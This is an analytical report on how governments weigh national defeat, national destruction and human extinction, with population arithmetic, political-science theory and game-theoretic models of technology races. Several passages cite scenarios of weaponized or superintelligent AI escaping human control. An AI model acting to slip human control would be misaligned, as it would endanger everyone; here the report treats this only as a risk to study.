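# Why states and humanity as a whole value catastrophic risks differently

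## National destruction, human extinction and the terms used here

A catastrophe can destroy one nation or the whole human species. For humanity, extinction is a much greater loss, since the destruction of one country, however terrible, leaves almost everyone else alive. But a government that counts only its own citizens' deaths would count as many if its country were destroyed as if humanity went extinct. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have asked whether governments really reason this way, whether it leads them to accept dangers to everyone, and whether anyone could justify it. These questions date from the first years of nuclear weapons and have arisen again with engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

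In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) describe military leaders deciding whether to give their weapons more autonomy. The leaders estimate that doing so would bring a 10 percent chance of losing control of weaponized AIs far more capable than people, which could end in human extinction. They also estimate a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. In another version, the 10 percent is the chance that automating research on biological weapons leads to the leak of a deadly pathogen. Hendrycks et al. argue that rational leaders may accept the risk of extinction because people at war often see the conflict as a struggle for existence.

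The example is hypothetical, its percentages are illustrative, and it is not evidence that any government has reasoned this way. The leaders' choice is still puzzling, because extinction would kill their own people along with everyone else, which by any count is worse for them than losing a war that most of their people would survive. The gamble makes sense only if they think the loss from defeat is a sizeable fraction of the loss from extinction. Someone who counted all eight billion people now alive, and anyone who might live after them, would be unlikely to put it that high. So either the leaders are leaving most of those people out, or they have the facts wrong, or they are in a position where counting correctly does not help them.

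### From defeat to extinction

The word "existential" causes part of the trouble because people apply it both to a war their country might lose and to the end of the human species. This report uses five narrower terms to distinguish these cases.

*National defeat* means losing a war or a technological race while most of the population stays alive. In *The fate of the Earth*, a book on nuclear war, Jonathan Schell (1982) discusses the case that most worried Western planners at the time, in which the Soviet Union uses its larger conventional forces to beat the NATO armies in Europe. The United States reserved the right to use nuclear weapons rather than accept such a defeat.

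*National destruction* means the death of most of a nation's people and the end of its state, while the rest of humanity survives. Schell imagines a country's leaders surviving in shelters or aircraft after a nuclear first strike has annihilated it. They still command missiles and submarines. He asks what they could rationally hope to achieve by firing back, since they have no nation left to defend and their strike might cause human extinction. He leaves open whether they would fire, because they might want revenge even without a rational reason to retaliate. A leader who cared only about compatriots would have almost nothing left to gain or lose by firing.

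*Global catastrophe* means an event that kills a large share of the world's people. The Black Death is the usual example. Hendrycks and colleagues put its toll at 200 million, a high estimate, and equate that with four billion deaths today, about half of everyone alive.

*Existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Besides extinction, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a permanent dystopia, in which billions of people might live with no way out for them or their descendants. An existential catastrophe therefore need not kill anybody. The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe, because the survivors recovered.

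*Human extinction* is the death of every human being, and so the loss of all future generations. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the strict biological definition, under which no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains, and notes that this condition is hard to meet. People live scattered across the globe, some depend far less than others on modern infrastructure, and some might adapt even after every familiar institution had gone. The collapse of civilization therefore does not imply extinction. Extinction could also happen without a prior collapse. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines an infectious disease that makes nearly everyone sterile. If it sterilized everyone and nobody found a cure, all the people now alive could still live to old age, but humanity would be extinct once the last of them died.

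A defeated people can resent its conquerors, outlast them and raise grandchildren, whereas extinction ends every human purpose at once. *The fate of the Earth* describes it as "not the defeat of some purpose but an abyss". For convenience, analysts sometimes treat the two as equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of how devices built into AI chips might support agreements between rival states, includes a model in which a state considers decisive disempowerment by a rival exactly as bad as nuclear war or a takeover by AI that humans cannot control. The study calls this assumption probably unrealistic, because states would rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

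If defeat is milder than the model assumes, a state has less to lose by racing, since racing carries some risk of defeat. This makes breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting in some cases, especially where the chance of a worldwide disaster is low. Leaders who take a calmer view of defeat will therefore not necessarily be more careful with everyone else's lives.

### One nation on the scale of all humanity

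Parfit asks his readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's existing population.
3. A nuclear war that kills 100 percent.

Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people, and a war that kills all of humanity. Everyone can agree that each is worse than the one before. Parfit believes most people would see the larger difference in badness between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, though he cites no survey. He thinks the difference between the two wars is very much greater, since only the second takes away the whole future of civilization.

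National destruction is not one of the three outcomes. A war that destroyed one country and spared the others would fall between peace and the war that kills 99 percent of people. By number of deaths it would be much closer to peace, because the United States has about 4 percent of the world's people and India, the most populous country, has a little under a fifth. Anyone who shares the view that the future matters most would place it closer still, because the survivors could carry on.

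A government that counts only its own people ranks the same outcomes differently, treating national destruction as equal to human extinction. How bad it considers a war that kills 99 percent of humanity depends on who survives. If the surviving 1 percent includes some of its own citizens, a remnant of the nation might recover. If all the survivors live elsewhere, the government has lost as much as it would if humanity went extinct, because it places no value on humanity continuing on another continent.

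The story of the sterilizing disease shows what else this way of counting implies. In Parfit's full version, "How Only France Survives", French scientists make just enough antidote for the population of France, and all other nations die out. Parfit uses the story against the principle that the best outcome is the one with the highest average quality of life. The French were the best-off people in the world, so the average rises when everyone else disappears, and the principle absurdly implies that this is a better outcome. A French government that counted only the French would record a small loss, because France could no longer import new foreign art, literature and technology. On this way of counting, the ruin of one's own country is as bad as the ruin of everything, and the ruin of every other country hardly matters. People who find the first implication natural may be less comfortable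 with the second.

### Sovereignty and survival

Schell made the best-known statement of the conflict between nation and species. Statesmen said that they kept nuclear weapons only to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. He replied that they could disarm if this were their only aim. They also kept the weapons to defend national interests, by threatening a war that might kill everyone. He concluded that the states with nuclear arsenals set "a higher value on national sovereignty" than on the survival of the species. They would prefer to have both sovereignty and survival, he wrote, but they were prepared to end mankind in the attempt to protect their own countries.

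He compared the arrangement to a room in which several people, each with valuables that the others want, stand around a bomb big enough to kill them all. Each holds a switch. They keep assuring one another that the bomb is there to keep the peace and that only a madman would set it off. When they quarrel over who owns what, they swear that they will set it off if they do not get their way.

*The fate of extinction arguments* (Martin, 1983) reduces the book to three claims: a full-scale nuclear war has a good chance of causing extinction, extinction is immeasurably worse than the largest massacre short of it, and the system of nation-states is the root of the threat. Martin notes that none of these claims was new. In November 1945, Bertrand Russell had told the House of Lords to consider the bomb in terms of the future of mankind, and not just the next few years. The first claim concerns the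 physical effects of nuclear war, and the argument about sovereignty can hold without it. If a nuclear war would have left some people alive, the leaders of the time were risking a global catastrophe rather than extinction, but they were still risking other people's countries to defend their own.

A more recent version of the argument comes from the study of economic growth. In some models, extinction risk is a by-product of growth and technology that spending on safety can reduce, and a single planner chooses the balance between growth and safety for the whole world. One objection is that assuming a single planner leaves out most of the problem. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals, which countries build because they fear each other. A country may also consider falling hopelessly behind a rival in technology to be as bad as the destruction of the world. If it does, it will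 race to develop that technology, however rich it is and however well it understands the danger.

Defenders of the models can answer that countries spend too little on preventing extinction mainly because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and cannot help pay. Countries also underspend because protection from extinction is a global public good, meaning that it benefits every country whether or not it paid. On one rough guess, the United States would pay perhaps ten times as much to lower the risk if it cared about foreigners as much as Americans. It would pay many orders of magnitude more if it still cared only about what happens inside its borders but stopped discounting the future merely for being later.

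The problem with this answer is that concern for the distant future raises the stakes of winning as well as of surviving. Someone who thinks centuries ahead may care intensely about which religion or political system will prevail. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists argued for a preemptive war on the grounds that totalitarian rule might otherwise last indefinitely. Caring about the distant future but not about outsiders might therefore make a race more dangerous. The claim about spending is a guess, and it assumes that rivals would not change their behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

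### Values, beliefs and incentives

A government's values may explain why it goes ahead with a weapon that puts the whole world at some risk. It may have a parochial concern, giving outsiders little or no weight compared with its own people. It may also have a short time horizon, ignoring consequences beyond the next few years or decades. A government can have either without the other. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) kept them apart when he wrote about the Cold War question of whether it would be better to be "red or dead", that is, to live under communism or to die in a nuclear war. He thought the question too narrow because the interests of non-Americans and future generations also counted.

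Alternatively, the government may value everybody's life but not believe in the danger. Schell argued that no sane person would set out to exterminate the species, so it could happen only as a side effect of something people did intend, such as defending their country, and only if they did not fully grasp what they were doing. Some of the people in his room suspect that the bomb would kill the others and spare whoever set it off. Beliefs about defeat matter too. A leader who expects the enemy to massacre the population after a surrender thinks that he is facing national destruction. If he is wrong, he has misjudged the enemy's intentions, and his gamble does not prove that he places little value on foreign lives.

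The remaining explanation is that leaders see the danger and care about it, but their incentives and institutions stop them from acting. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which military commanders hand more and more control to automated systems. The commanders know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer every country to automate less, but they continue because they do not trust their rivals to hold back. Domestic incentives can have a similar effect. A politician whose term ends in three years gains little from a precaution whose benefits come in thirty.

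These three governments may look identical from the outside, so evidence for one explanation is easily mistaken for evidence of another. Schell sometimes makes this mistake. He infers from the nuclear powers' arsenals and threats that they valued sovereignty above survival. But he also writes that governments formally represent only their own people, and that any nation that stepped back would leave its independence at the mercy of its adversaries. Leaders in that position might build the same arsenals even if they valued human survival above everything else. Schell also grants that the leaders of both superpowers shrank from nuclear war out of ordinary humanity, which is hard to reconcile with the ranking he ascribes to their states.

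Political scientists call this the problem of telling preferences from strategies, and Frieden's *Actors and Preferences in International Relations* (1999) is a standard treatment. Preferences concern the outcomes an actor wants, while strategies are the means it picks, given what others want and what the situation allows. According to Wikisum's anonymous notes on the chapter, it follows that a "revealed preference", one inferred from conduct, mixes the actor's true preferences with its strategy and constraints.

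One way to distinguish the explanations is to ask what would change the government's conduct. If better evidence of the danger is enough, the cause was a belief. If the government stops once it can verify that its rivals have stopped, the cause was its incentives. If it knows the risk and could join a workable agreement, but continues in order to gain an advantage, low regard for outsiders becomes a plausible explanation. Real cases are seldom this clear, and the causes can reinforce each other, since people find it convenient to doubt a danger they cannot escape.

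A government that prepares badly for a pandemic leaves its own citizens to die along with foreigners, so caring only about its own people cannot fully explain the neglect. A survey in which citizens give equal weight to foreign lives is evidence about their values, but much weaker evidence about what their government would do if a rival were close to catching up.

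## How the ranking depends on whom a government counts

Whether a government that cares less about foreigners than about its own people will gamble with everyone's lives depends on how much less it cares. Two quantities make this precise. The *foreign weight*, written w, is how much a valuer counts a foreigner's life when a compatriot's life counts as 1. The *loss ratio* is the loss from human extinction divided by the loss from national destruction, as the same valuer counts them. Suppose that national destruction kills every compatriot and no foreigner, and that the government counts only people now alive. Then:

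loss ratio = (compatriots + w × foreigners) ÷ compatriots = 1 + w × (foreigners ÷ compatriots)

The calculations in this section are the report's own and use rounded populations. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Projects U.S. and World Populations on New Year's Day* (2024) puts the US population at 341 million at the start of 2025, and the Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. That leaves about 7.9 billion people outside the United States, or 23 for every American.

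A US government that gives foreigners no weight has a loss ratio of 1, so it considers extinction as bad as the destruction of the United States. If it counts a hundred foreigners as one American (w = 0.01), the ratio rises only to about 1.2. The ratio is 3.3 at w = 0.1 and 24 at w = 1. The last case is cosmopolitanism, the view that nationality does not affect how much a person's life counts.

A country's size matters as much as the weight its government gives foreigners. A country of five million people has about 1,640 foreigners for every citizen, so a foreign weight of 0.01 gives its government a loss ratio of 17. Two governments that give foreigners the same weight can therefore rank these catastrophes very differently, and the larger country's government will look more callous.

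### Adding future generations

A longer time horizon does not raise the ratio for a government that cares only about compatriots, even though extinction ends all later generations. National destruction also ends the nation's later generations, so the government loses the same descendants in both catastrophes, however many centuries of them it counts.

| Whom the government counts | Loss ratio, people now alive | Loss ratio, with 100 billion future people added |
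|---|---|---|
| Compatriots only | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone equally | 24 | about 300 |

A hundred billion is a modest estimate of the number of people yet to be born. The Jamaica Gleaner (2025) reported an estimate of 4.2 births a second worldwide, and at that rate 100 billion births would take about 750 years. It would take longer if the population shrank, as the U.S. Census Bureau expects after a peak of 10.6 billion in 2092.

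The increase from 24 to 300 depends on the assumption that destroying one nation does not reduce the number of people who live in the future. Survivors elsewhere would have to make up the lost population. If they never did, and the world's population stayed 4 percent smaller than it would have been, destroying the United States would also prevent about 4 billion future lives, and the ratio would fall back to 24.

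A little concern for outsiders is also not enough to produce the jump. If a government counts its own descendants in full and foreigners, living or not yet born, at a tenth, adding the 100 billion raises its ratio from 3.3 to less than 4, because national destruction already takes away most of the future it cares about. The answer changes if the government thinks of distant generations as belonging to no nation in particular. If it gave living foreigners no weight but counted each of the 100 billion, whatever their nationality, at a hundredth of a living compatriot, its ratio would be about 4.

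A long horizon can matter to a pure nationalist only if the nation could recover from destruction. If a tenth of the nation survived and their descendants rebuilt it, a patient nationalist would fear extinction far more than destruction, because only extinction would be final. The ratio of 1 applies to a nation that does not recover.

### A 10 percent risk against a 99 percent risk

The military leaders described earlier face a 10 percent risk of human extinction if they go ahead with a weapon and a 99 percent risk of losing a war if they hold back. Suppose first that losing the war means national destruction. A government that multiplies each loss by its probability will go ahead if its loss ratio is below 9.9, because a tenth of the loss from extinction is then smaller than 99 percent of the loss from destruction.

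A state the size of the United States therefore refuses the gamble only if its foreign weight exceeds about 0.38. A government that counted three foreigners as one American would still take the gamble, though many people would consider that weighting fairly generous to foreigners.

A state of 1.4 billion people, roughly the size of China or India, accepts the gamble even at w = 1 if it counts only people now alive, because its loss ratio is then 5.9. A 10 percent risk of extinction means 820 million expected deaths, whereas a 99 percent risk to 1.4 billion people means almost 1.4 billion. An impartial observer who ignored future people would make the same choice. Including 100 billion later people raises the ratio to 77 and reverses the decision. For the largest countries, then, accepting such a risk does not by itself show that a government favors its own citizens, since a short time horizon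 could explain it just as well.

In the original example, however, the leaders risk only national defeat. The table shows how much this matters for a US-sized state that counts only the living.

| Foreign weight | Highest extinction risk it accepts to escape a 99% risk of national destruction | How bad defeat must be, relative to destruction, before it accepts a 10% extinction risk to escape a 99% risk of defeat |
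|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 80% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 34% |
| 1 | 4% | more than twice as bad |

The result in this example depends heavily on equating defeat with destruction. If defeat is only a tenth as bad, even a state that counts only its own people narrowly refuses the gamble, since its expected loss is 9.9 percent of the nation if it holds back and 10 percent if it goes ahead. So a government with no regard for foreigners may refuse because it has a realistic view of defeat, while one with considerable regard for them may accept because it expects defeat to mean annihilation.

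The calculation favors the weapon by assuming that going ahead removes all danger of defeat. If the state would still face a 50% chance of destruction after escaping extinction, a weight of 0.19 on foreigners would be enough to make it refuse. The calculation also holds the rival's conduct fixed, unlike models of technological races.

### What leaders and their supporters stand to lose

A leader who thinks only of himself may reach the same ranking without any view about foreigners. National destruction would probably kill him, or at least end his career, and extinction would certainly do both, so his personal loss ratio is close to 1 whatever the size of his country. Leaders differ more in how much they would personally lose from defeat. In the example above, a selfish leader would go ahead if losing the war were a little more than a tenth as bad for him as dying. A dictator who expects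 his conquerors to hang him would therefore go ahead, but a prime minister who expects only to lose an election might not.

Evidence on what happens to leaders after wars only partly supports this. *War outcomes and leader tenure* finds that battlefield results affect how long democratic leaders stay in office if people hold them responsible for entering the war. The same is true of autocrats held responsible, but only if their institutions make them vulnerable to removal. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war, and kept power. He lost his office, and later his life, after invaders took Baghdad in 2003. Leaders like him have much more personal reason to fear conquest than an ordinary defeat.

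What a leader expects after leaving office may also matter more than the chance of leaving it. This would help explain why German and Russian leaders in the First World War fought on after they realised they were losing.

Even a selfish leader has to keep some other people happy, and selectorate theory describes who they are. In the version set out in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), every country has a *selectorate*, the people with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and a *winning coalition*, the smallest group of them whose support keeps the leader in office. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state it may be the party members, and the coalition may be a handful of generals and officials.

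Leaders win support with private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, and with public goods, such as the rule of law and national security, which benefit every resident. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues imagine a leader with $1,000, all of which she could spend on a public good worth $20 to each resident. If she needs ten supporters, she can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs a hundred, she can give them only $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At fifty supporters, the two options are worth the same to them. Leaders who need more supporters therefore have more reason to provide public goods.

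The size of the selectorate matters too. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the challenger's eventual coalition. In the model, the chance of getting one is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. When a few people rule and many could replace them, supporters have a lot to lose by defecting, so they stay loyal even to a leader who performs badly. This fits the finding that some autocrats can stay in power after losing wars.

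The theory is easy to extend to attitudes to extinction, although it was not written to explain them and its model contains no wars or catastrophes. Everyone in the model lives in one country. A leader who keeps office gets the value of holding it plus whatever she has not spent, and a leader who loses office gets zero. Neither foreigners nor people not yet born can remove her, so she has the same reason to leave both groups out of account.

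On this extension, a democratic leader has more reason than a dictator to protect the population from a pandemic or a runaway technology, because safety is a public good at home as well as abroad. But she has that reason for her voters' sake, and their deaths would count as much in a national catastrophe as in a global one. Democracy might therefore make a government more careful while leaving its loss ratio at 1.

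The prediction changes if voters care about foreigners. The theory specifies whom a leader must please, but not what those people want. If enough of her coalition demanded it, a leader who did not care about the rest of the world would still have to act as if she did. How much citizens care about foreigners therefore matters more in a democracy than in a dictatorship, where the private views of a few people may decide policy.

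The theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions will be choosier about starting wars but will try harder to win one that drags on, and there is some evidence that they do try harder. It therefore does not show that democracies are less likely to gamble to avoid defeat. Where a leader depends on a small coalition, a dangerous weapons programme might continue because it pays the leader's supporters, whatever anyone thinks about national survival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues note that national defence, though a public good, also brings private benefits to those who supply it, especially when governments hand contracts to cronies.

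### The survival of the state

The best-known explanation in international relations comes from realism, which holds that states must look after themselves because they live in anarchy, with no higher authority to protect them. This explanation does not depend on selfish leaders or domestic politics. Kenneth Waltz, the founder of neorealism, held that a state can safely pursue other goals only if its survival is assured. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, traces the same premise through much of the discipline, including many of realism's critics. Hans Morgenthau, an earlier realist, wrote that the first purpose of any political organisation is to protect the biological survival of its members.

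For a government that puts its own state's survival before everything else, national destruction and extinction are equally bad because both end the state. Official doctrine contains similar ideas. Considine notes that the United States and France reserve nuclear weapons for the defence of "vital interests", that Russia cites its sovereignty and territorial integrity, and that Britain speaks of protecting its way of life. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that it could not say definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful when a state's survival was at stake, which left open the possibility that a state might lawfully use them to save itself, whatever the danger to others.

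But these phrases do not all describe the same loss. A country can lose territory, sovereignty or its way of life while nearly all its citizens live. *Making sense of survival* finds that neorealists use several distinct interpretations of the survival assumption and treat them as one. The political scientist Jennifer Mitzen, whom Considine cites, asks what a state's "body" is: its territory, its citizens' bodies or its sovereignty. If it is the citizens' bodies, defeat is much milder than destruction, and a realist state may refuse the gamble. If it is sovereignty, conquest, destruction and extinction all count as the death of the state. Realism therefore supports the ranking most strongly when it shifts from sovereignty to citizens' bodies without saying so.

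Realism gives a state no reason to neglect dangers that might kill everyone, including its own citizens, but it focuses attention on rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that realism explains responses to rival states well but offers little guidance on "threats without a threatener", such as climate change and pandemics.

Some nuclear strategists saw that national survival could itself be a reason for restraint. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that states should avoid total nuclear war at almost any cost, since it would be too destructive to leave even values like personal freedom intact. A state could accept this argument without caring about foreigners. In 1961, Glenn Snyder defined the winner of a nuclear war as the side whose power relative to its opponent was distinctly greater after the war than before. A state that wanted only relative power would count some of its rival's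 losses as gains. In the formula, the foreign weight for that rival would be negative, and the loss ratio could fall below 1. Extinction would then be slightly better than national destruction, because it would destroy the rival too. Few people would defend that conclusion, though it resembles the wish for revenge that might lead a destroyed country's surviving commanders to fire back.

It is also doubtful that states put survival first. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, argues that realists cannot satisfactorily explain reckless aggression such as Russia's war on Ukraine because they assume that states pursue security. He points out that many policies are compatible with a state's survival. Putting survival first does not explain why a government would take large risks when nobody threatens its existence.

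Other scholars think that nuclear weapons and similar dangers have made the realist starting point obsolete. *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats* argues that humanity's capacity to destroy itself overturns established ideas about security and survival. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) proposes treating humanity as a single group whose collective survival matters, as an alternative to national security. In the formula, this would remove the distinction between compatriots and foreigners. The proposal is a recommendation, not evidence that any government has adopted this approach.

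### The worth of a nation and the limits of feeling

People may also value their nation beyond the lives of its members. They may care that it keeps its language and governs itself. According to Considine, scholars of *ontological security*, a state's sense of its own identity, argue that preserving this identity can matter more to a state than even its physical survival.

This value belongs in the formula too. Suppose Americans thought the United States itself was worth as much as the lives of all its citizens, while other nations had no such worth. The losses from national destruction and extinction would rise by the same amount, doubling the loss from national destruction. For someone who counted every human life equally (w = 1), the loss ratio would fall from 24 to about 13, which would bring their ranking much closer to the parochial one.

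The effect on defeat is greater. If conquest killed nobody but ended the nation, a wholly parochial government would accept the 10 percent risk of extinction once it valued the nation at more than about 11 percent of its citizens' lives. For the United States, that is equivalent to 38 million lives. Valuing the nation itself may be the most plausible justification for treating defeat as close to destruction. But if Americans grant that other nations have the same kind of worth, extinction again becomes much worse than defeat, because it destroys all of them. Whether nations have moral standing of their own is a separate question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

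The last explanation is that concern may grow more slowly than the number of deaths, whatever the victims' nationality. People often feel only a little worse about a million deaths than about a hundred thousand. Suppose someone counts foreigners fully, but how bad a disaster seems to them grows with the square root of the number killed. For a US-sized country, extinction would kill 24 times as many people as national destruction, yet it would seem only about five times as bad. This person would accept the gamble, because refusing it requires extinction to seem 9.9 times as bad. From their choice alone, an observer might wrongly conclude that they counted a foreigner at about a sixth of a compatriot.

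Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking people about disasters that kill only their compatriots. Someone who only gives foreigners less weight should consider 10 million of these deaths ten times as bad as one million. Someone whose feelings respond weakly to numbers will consider them much less than ten times as bad.

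## Models of shared risks and technological races between states

A government facing a danger to everyone has to guess what other governments will do. They may pay for protection that the government would get for free, or they may be about to build the dangerous technology themselves. Models of both situations help separate what a government values from what its rivals pressure it to do.

### Who pays for protection

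Lower extinction risk is a global public good, so a country that pays for it bears the whole cost and gets only a share of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure is worth $100 billion to the people now alive, spread evenly among them. Americans would receive about $4.2 billion of that, so a US government that counted only benefits to Americans would pay no more than that amount, even if the measure cost $5 billion and nobody else was going to buy it. A country of five million people would pay at most about $61 million.

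If the US government valued each foreigner a tenth as much as a US citizen, it would pay up to almost $14 billion. If every government valued foreigners and citizens equally, none would gain from free-riding (leaving others to pay), because each would care as much about a foreign taxpayer's dollar as about a compatriot's. Free-riding between countries therefore results largely from governments valuing their own citizens more than foreigners.

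The short time horizon is a separate problem, because the $100 billion excludes the measure's value to people not yet born. A world government that cared only about its living citizens would end free-riding between countries but still spend far too little by the standards of anyone who counts later generations.

The harm from free-riding depends on the kind of protection. One country with a good space programme could deflect an asteroid by itself. If protecting its own people is worth more to it than the cost, it will do so, and everyone will be protected whether or not other countries contribute.

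An agreement not to create a dangerous pathogen fails if one capable country breaks it. Economists call such restraint a weakest-link good. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites genetic evidence that the virus behind the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 probably came from a research laboratory. If it did, a lapse at one laboratory was enough to start an epidemic, however careful the others were.

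A country can pay for asteroid defence, but restraining itself does not ensure that its rivals will do the same. Rivals that break an agreement may also gain more than the money they save. *The IAEA Solution* points out that new technologies often bring private benefits while spreading the risks widely.

Many dangers lie between these extremes and depend on how careful several countries are. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a state invests less in safety when more of the benefit goes to its rivals. As an example, they note that after 1985 states cut sulfur emissions far more than nitrogen oxide emissions, because a country that cuts sulfur keeps more of the benefit.

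### A race to build first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety. They had AI developers in mind, but the teams could equally be states. The race works as follows:

1. Each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
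3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
4. The winner's technology works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0, the team does not care who wins. At e = 1, the highest value in the model, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster. This describes a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

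They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. Against this, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, and it wins one time in n. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

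s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With two teams, µ = 1 and maximum enmity, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Halving the enmity raises safety to 1 and removes the danger. The formulas for better-informed teams are longer, and they give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
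|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. A small µ also makes it more dangerous, because teams can then overcome the small differences in skill by cutting corners. Extra teams usually increase the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at µ = 10 and maximum enmity, the risk falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because only weak teams take large risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

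Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that a race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that an ignorant team lacks. Whether open capabilities are more dangerous than secret ones depends on the other values in the model, as the table shows.

In this model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. In their version, a lead only improves a state's chances of winning, by an amount that depends on what they call *decisiveness*. When decisiveness is low, a state has little to gain from cutting corners. In their simulations with high enmity, open capabilities are more dangerous than secret ones only when decisiveness is also high. Otherwise openness reduces the danger, because a state that can see it is far behind may give up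 the race.

The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and the United States, which believed it was behind, built missiles quickly. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. This history fits the model, but it was chosen as an illustration, so it does not test the model.

Models of technological races can let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. Democracies may consider it worse than autocracies do, though the evidence for this comes from research on military casualties, not extinction risks. If so, a democracy will take more care when racing another democracy than when racing an autocracy, because a reckless rival makes caution less worthwhile. A government's carelessness in a race may therefore reflect its rival's values as much as its own.

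### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* whether a state could have selfish reasons to support a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans in almost every economically relevant domain. Their paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

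In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. The possible outcomes for each state are:

- A safe win is worth 1.
- A rival's safe win is worth 1 − W, where W is the *winner's advantage*. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing.
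- Uncontrolled superintelligence is worth −C to both states, and C can be as large as one likes.

Racing improves a state's chance of winning by an amount that depends on technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, a slight lead almost guarantees victory. If two rivals are equal and σ = 0.1, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

Whether a state should pause depends on what its rival does. For equal rivals, the conditions are:

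pause if the rival pauses: C ≥ ½ × W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) − 1

pause even if the rival races: C ≥ ½ × s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) − 1

Here s is the safety level of a state that races, exp is the exponential function, and B = (1 − s) ÷ σ measures how much speed a state gains by racing. If one state is ahead, the ½ becomes the trailing state's chance of winning when both pause.

With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least about 1.6. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 0.5, these thresholds fall to about 0.3 and 3.9.

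The next table gives a state's expected payoffs at W = 1 for three values of C. The last column uses Roussel and colleagues' names for the resulting situations.

| C | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.43 | Preemption: both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Trust: each does what it expects the other to do |
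| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Safe Harmony: both pause |

At C = 0, a government values catastrophe and total defeat equally, at zero, and it will race whatever its rival does. If both governments think this way, both race and each ends up with 0.43 instead of 0.50. Neither can improve its own position by slowing down, even if both understand the danger perfectly well.

The fourth situation, *Subversion*, arises only between unequal rivals. If the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time when both pause, then for values of C between about 1.4 and 3.6, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races. The front-runner can be careful because it still has a 62 percent chance of winning. Racing raises the laggard's chance from 12 to 38 percent, which makes the risk worthwhile for the laggard.

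In Armstrong and colleagues' model, disaster is already worse than defeat whenever enmity is below 1. Roussel and colleagues let the loss from catastrophe exceed the value of victory and present this as an advance, but their payoffs are equivalent to the older ones because only the relative sizes of the losses matter. Compared with winning safely, a state loses 1 + C in a catastrophe and W in a defeat, which corresponds to an enmity of W ÷ (1 + C) in the older model. The more important change is that states must choose between racing and pausing, whereas in the older model they can choose any level of safety.

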